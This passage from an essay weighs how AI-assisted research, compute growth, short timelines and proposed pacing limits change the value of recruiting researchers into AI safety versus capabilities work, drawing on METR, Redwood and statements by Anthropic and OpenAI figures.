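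Other estimates of the boost are lower. In a May survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Redwood's model to argue that research computing power probably grew too, which cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half.

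That would be consistent with Anthropic's compute spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* spending of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Some of this presumably pays for serving customers. But if computing power for experiments also quadrupled, then under Redwood's model a new capabilities researcher would contribute about 1.9 times as much as before.

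Better algorithms matter more when companies rely less on ever larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that much of the recent improvement in AI came from algorithms and that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on them. But he also called computing power an important foundation, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

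AI assistance changes $w$ only if it helps safety and capabilities researchers unequally, and there are reasons to expect that it will. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Capabilities researchers have more of these tasks, since they can often check an idea by training a small model and looking at its score. It is harder to check whether a model is honest. If AI takes over the checkable work first, human judgement will be scarcer in safety, and $w$ will rise.

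Access to computing power could have the opposite effect. Safety researchers outside the companies may have many AI-generated ideas and no way to test them on a large model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power. If companies reported those figures separately for safety and capabilities, outsiders could at least see which group of researchers was waiting longer to run experiments.

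Faster AI progress also makes long training less worthwhile. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If a newcomer needs two years to become useful and then works for eight, those eight years count as about 2.7 years of work done now at the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount. They count as 0.5 if there is instead a 50% chance each year that people have already made the decisive choices about advanced AI. An experienced machine learning researcher who switches today loses much less, so short timelines favour Olah's plan to convert existing researchers over his plan to train biologists. Short timelines also reduce the harm from newcomers who would have moved into capabilities work several years from now.

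Companies may choose to slow down, which would change the value of recruits again. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to follow instructions. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but notes that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

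At such a limit, one more pretraining researcher would achieve little until the company reached the milestone, although they could work on the later training instead. One more interpretability researcher might help the company reach the milestone sooner, and their good safety work would then speed up capabilities. Whether this counted as a harm would depend on whether the milestone was a good test of safety.
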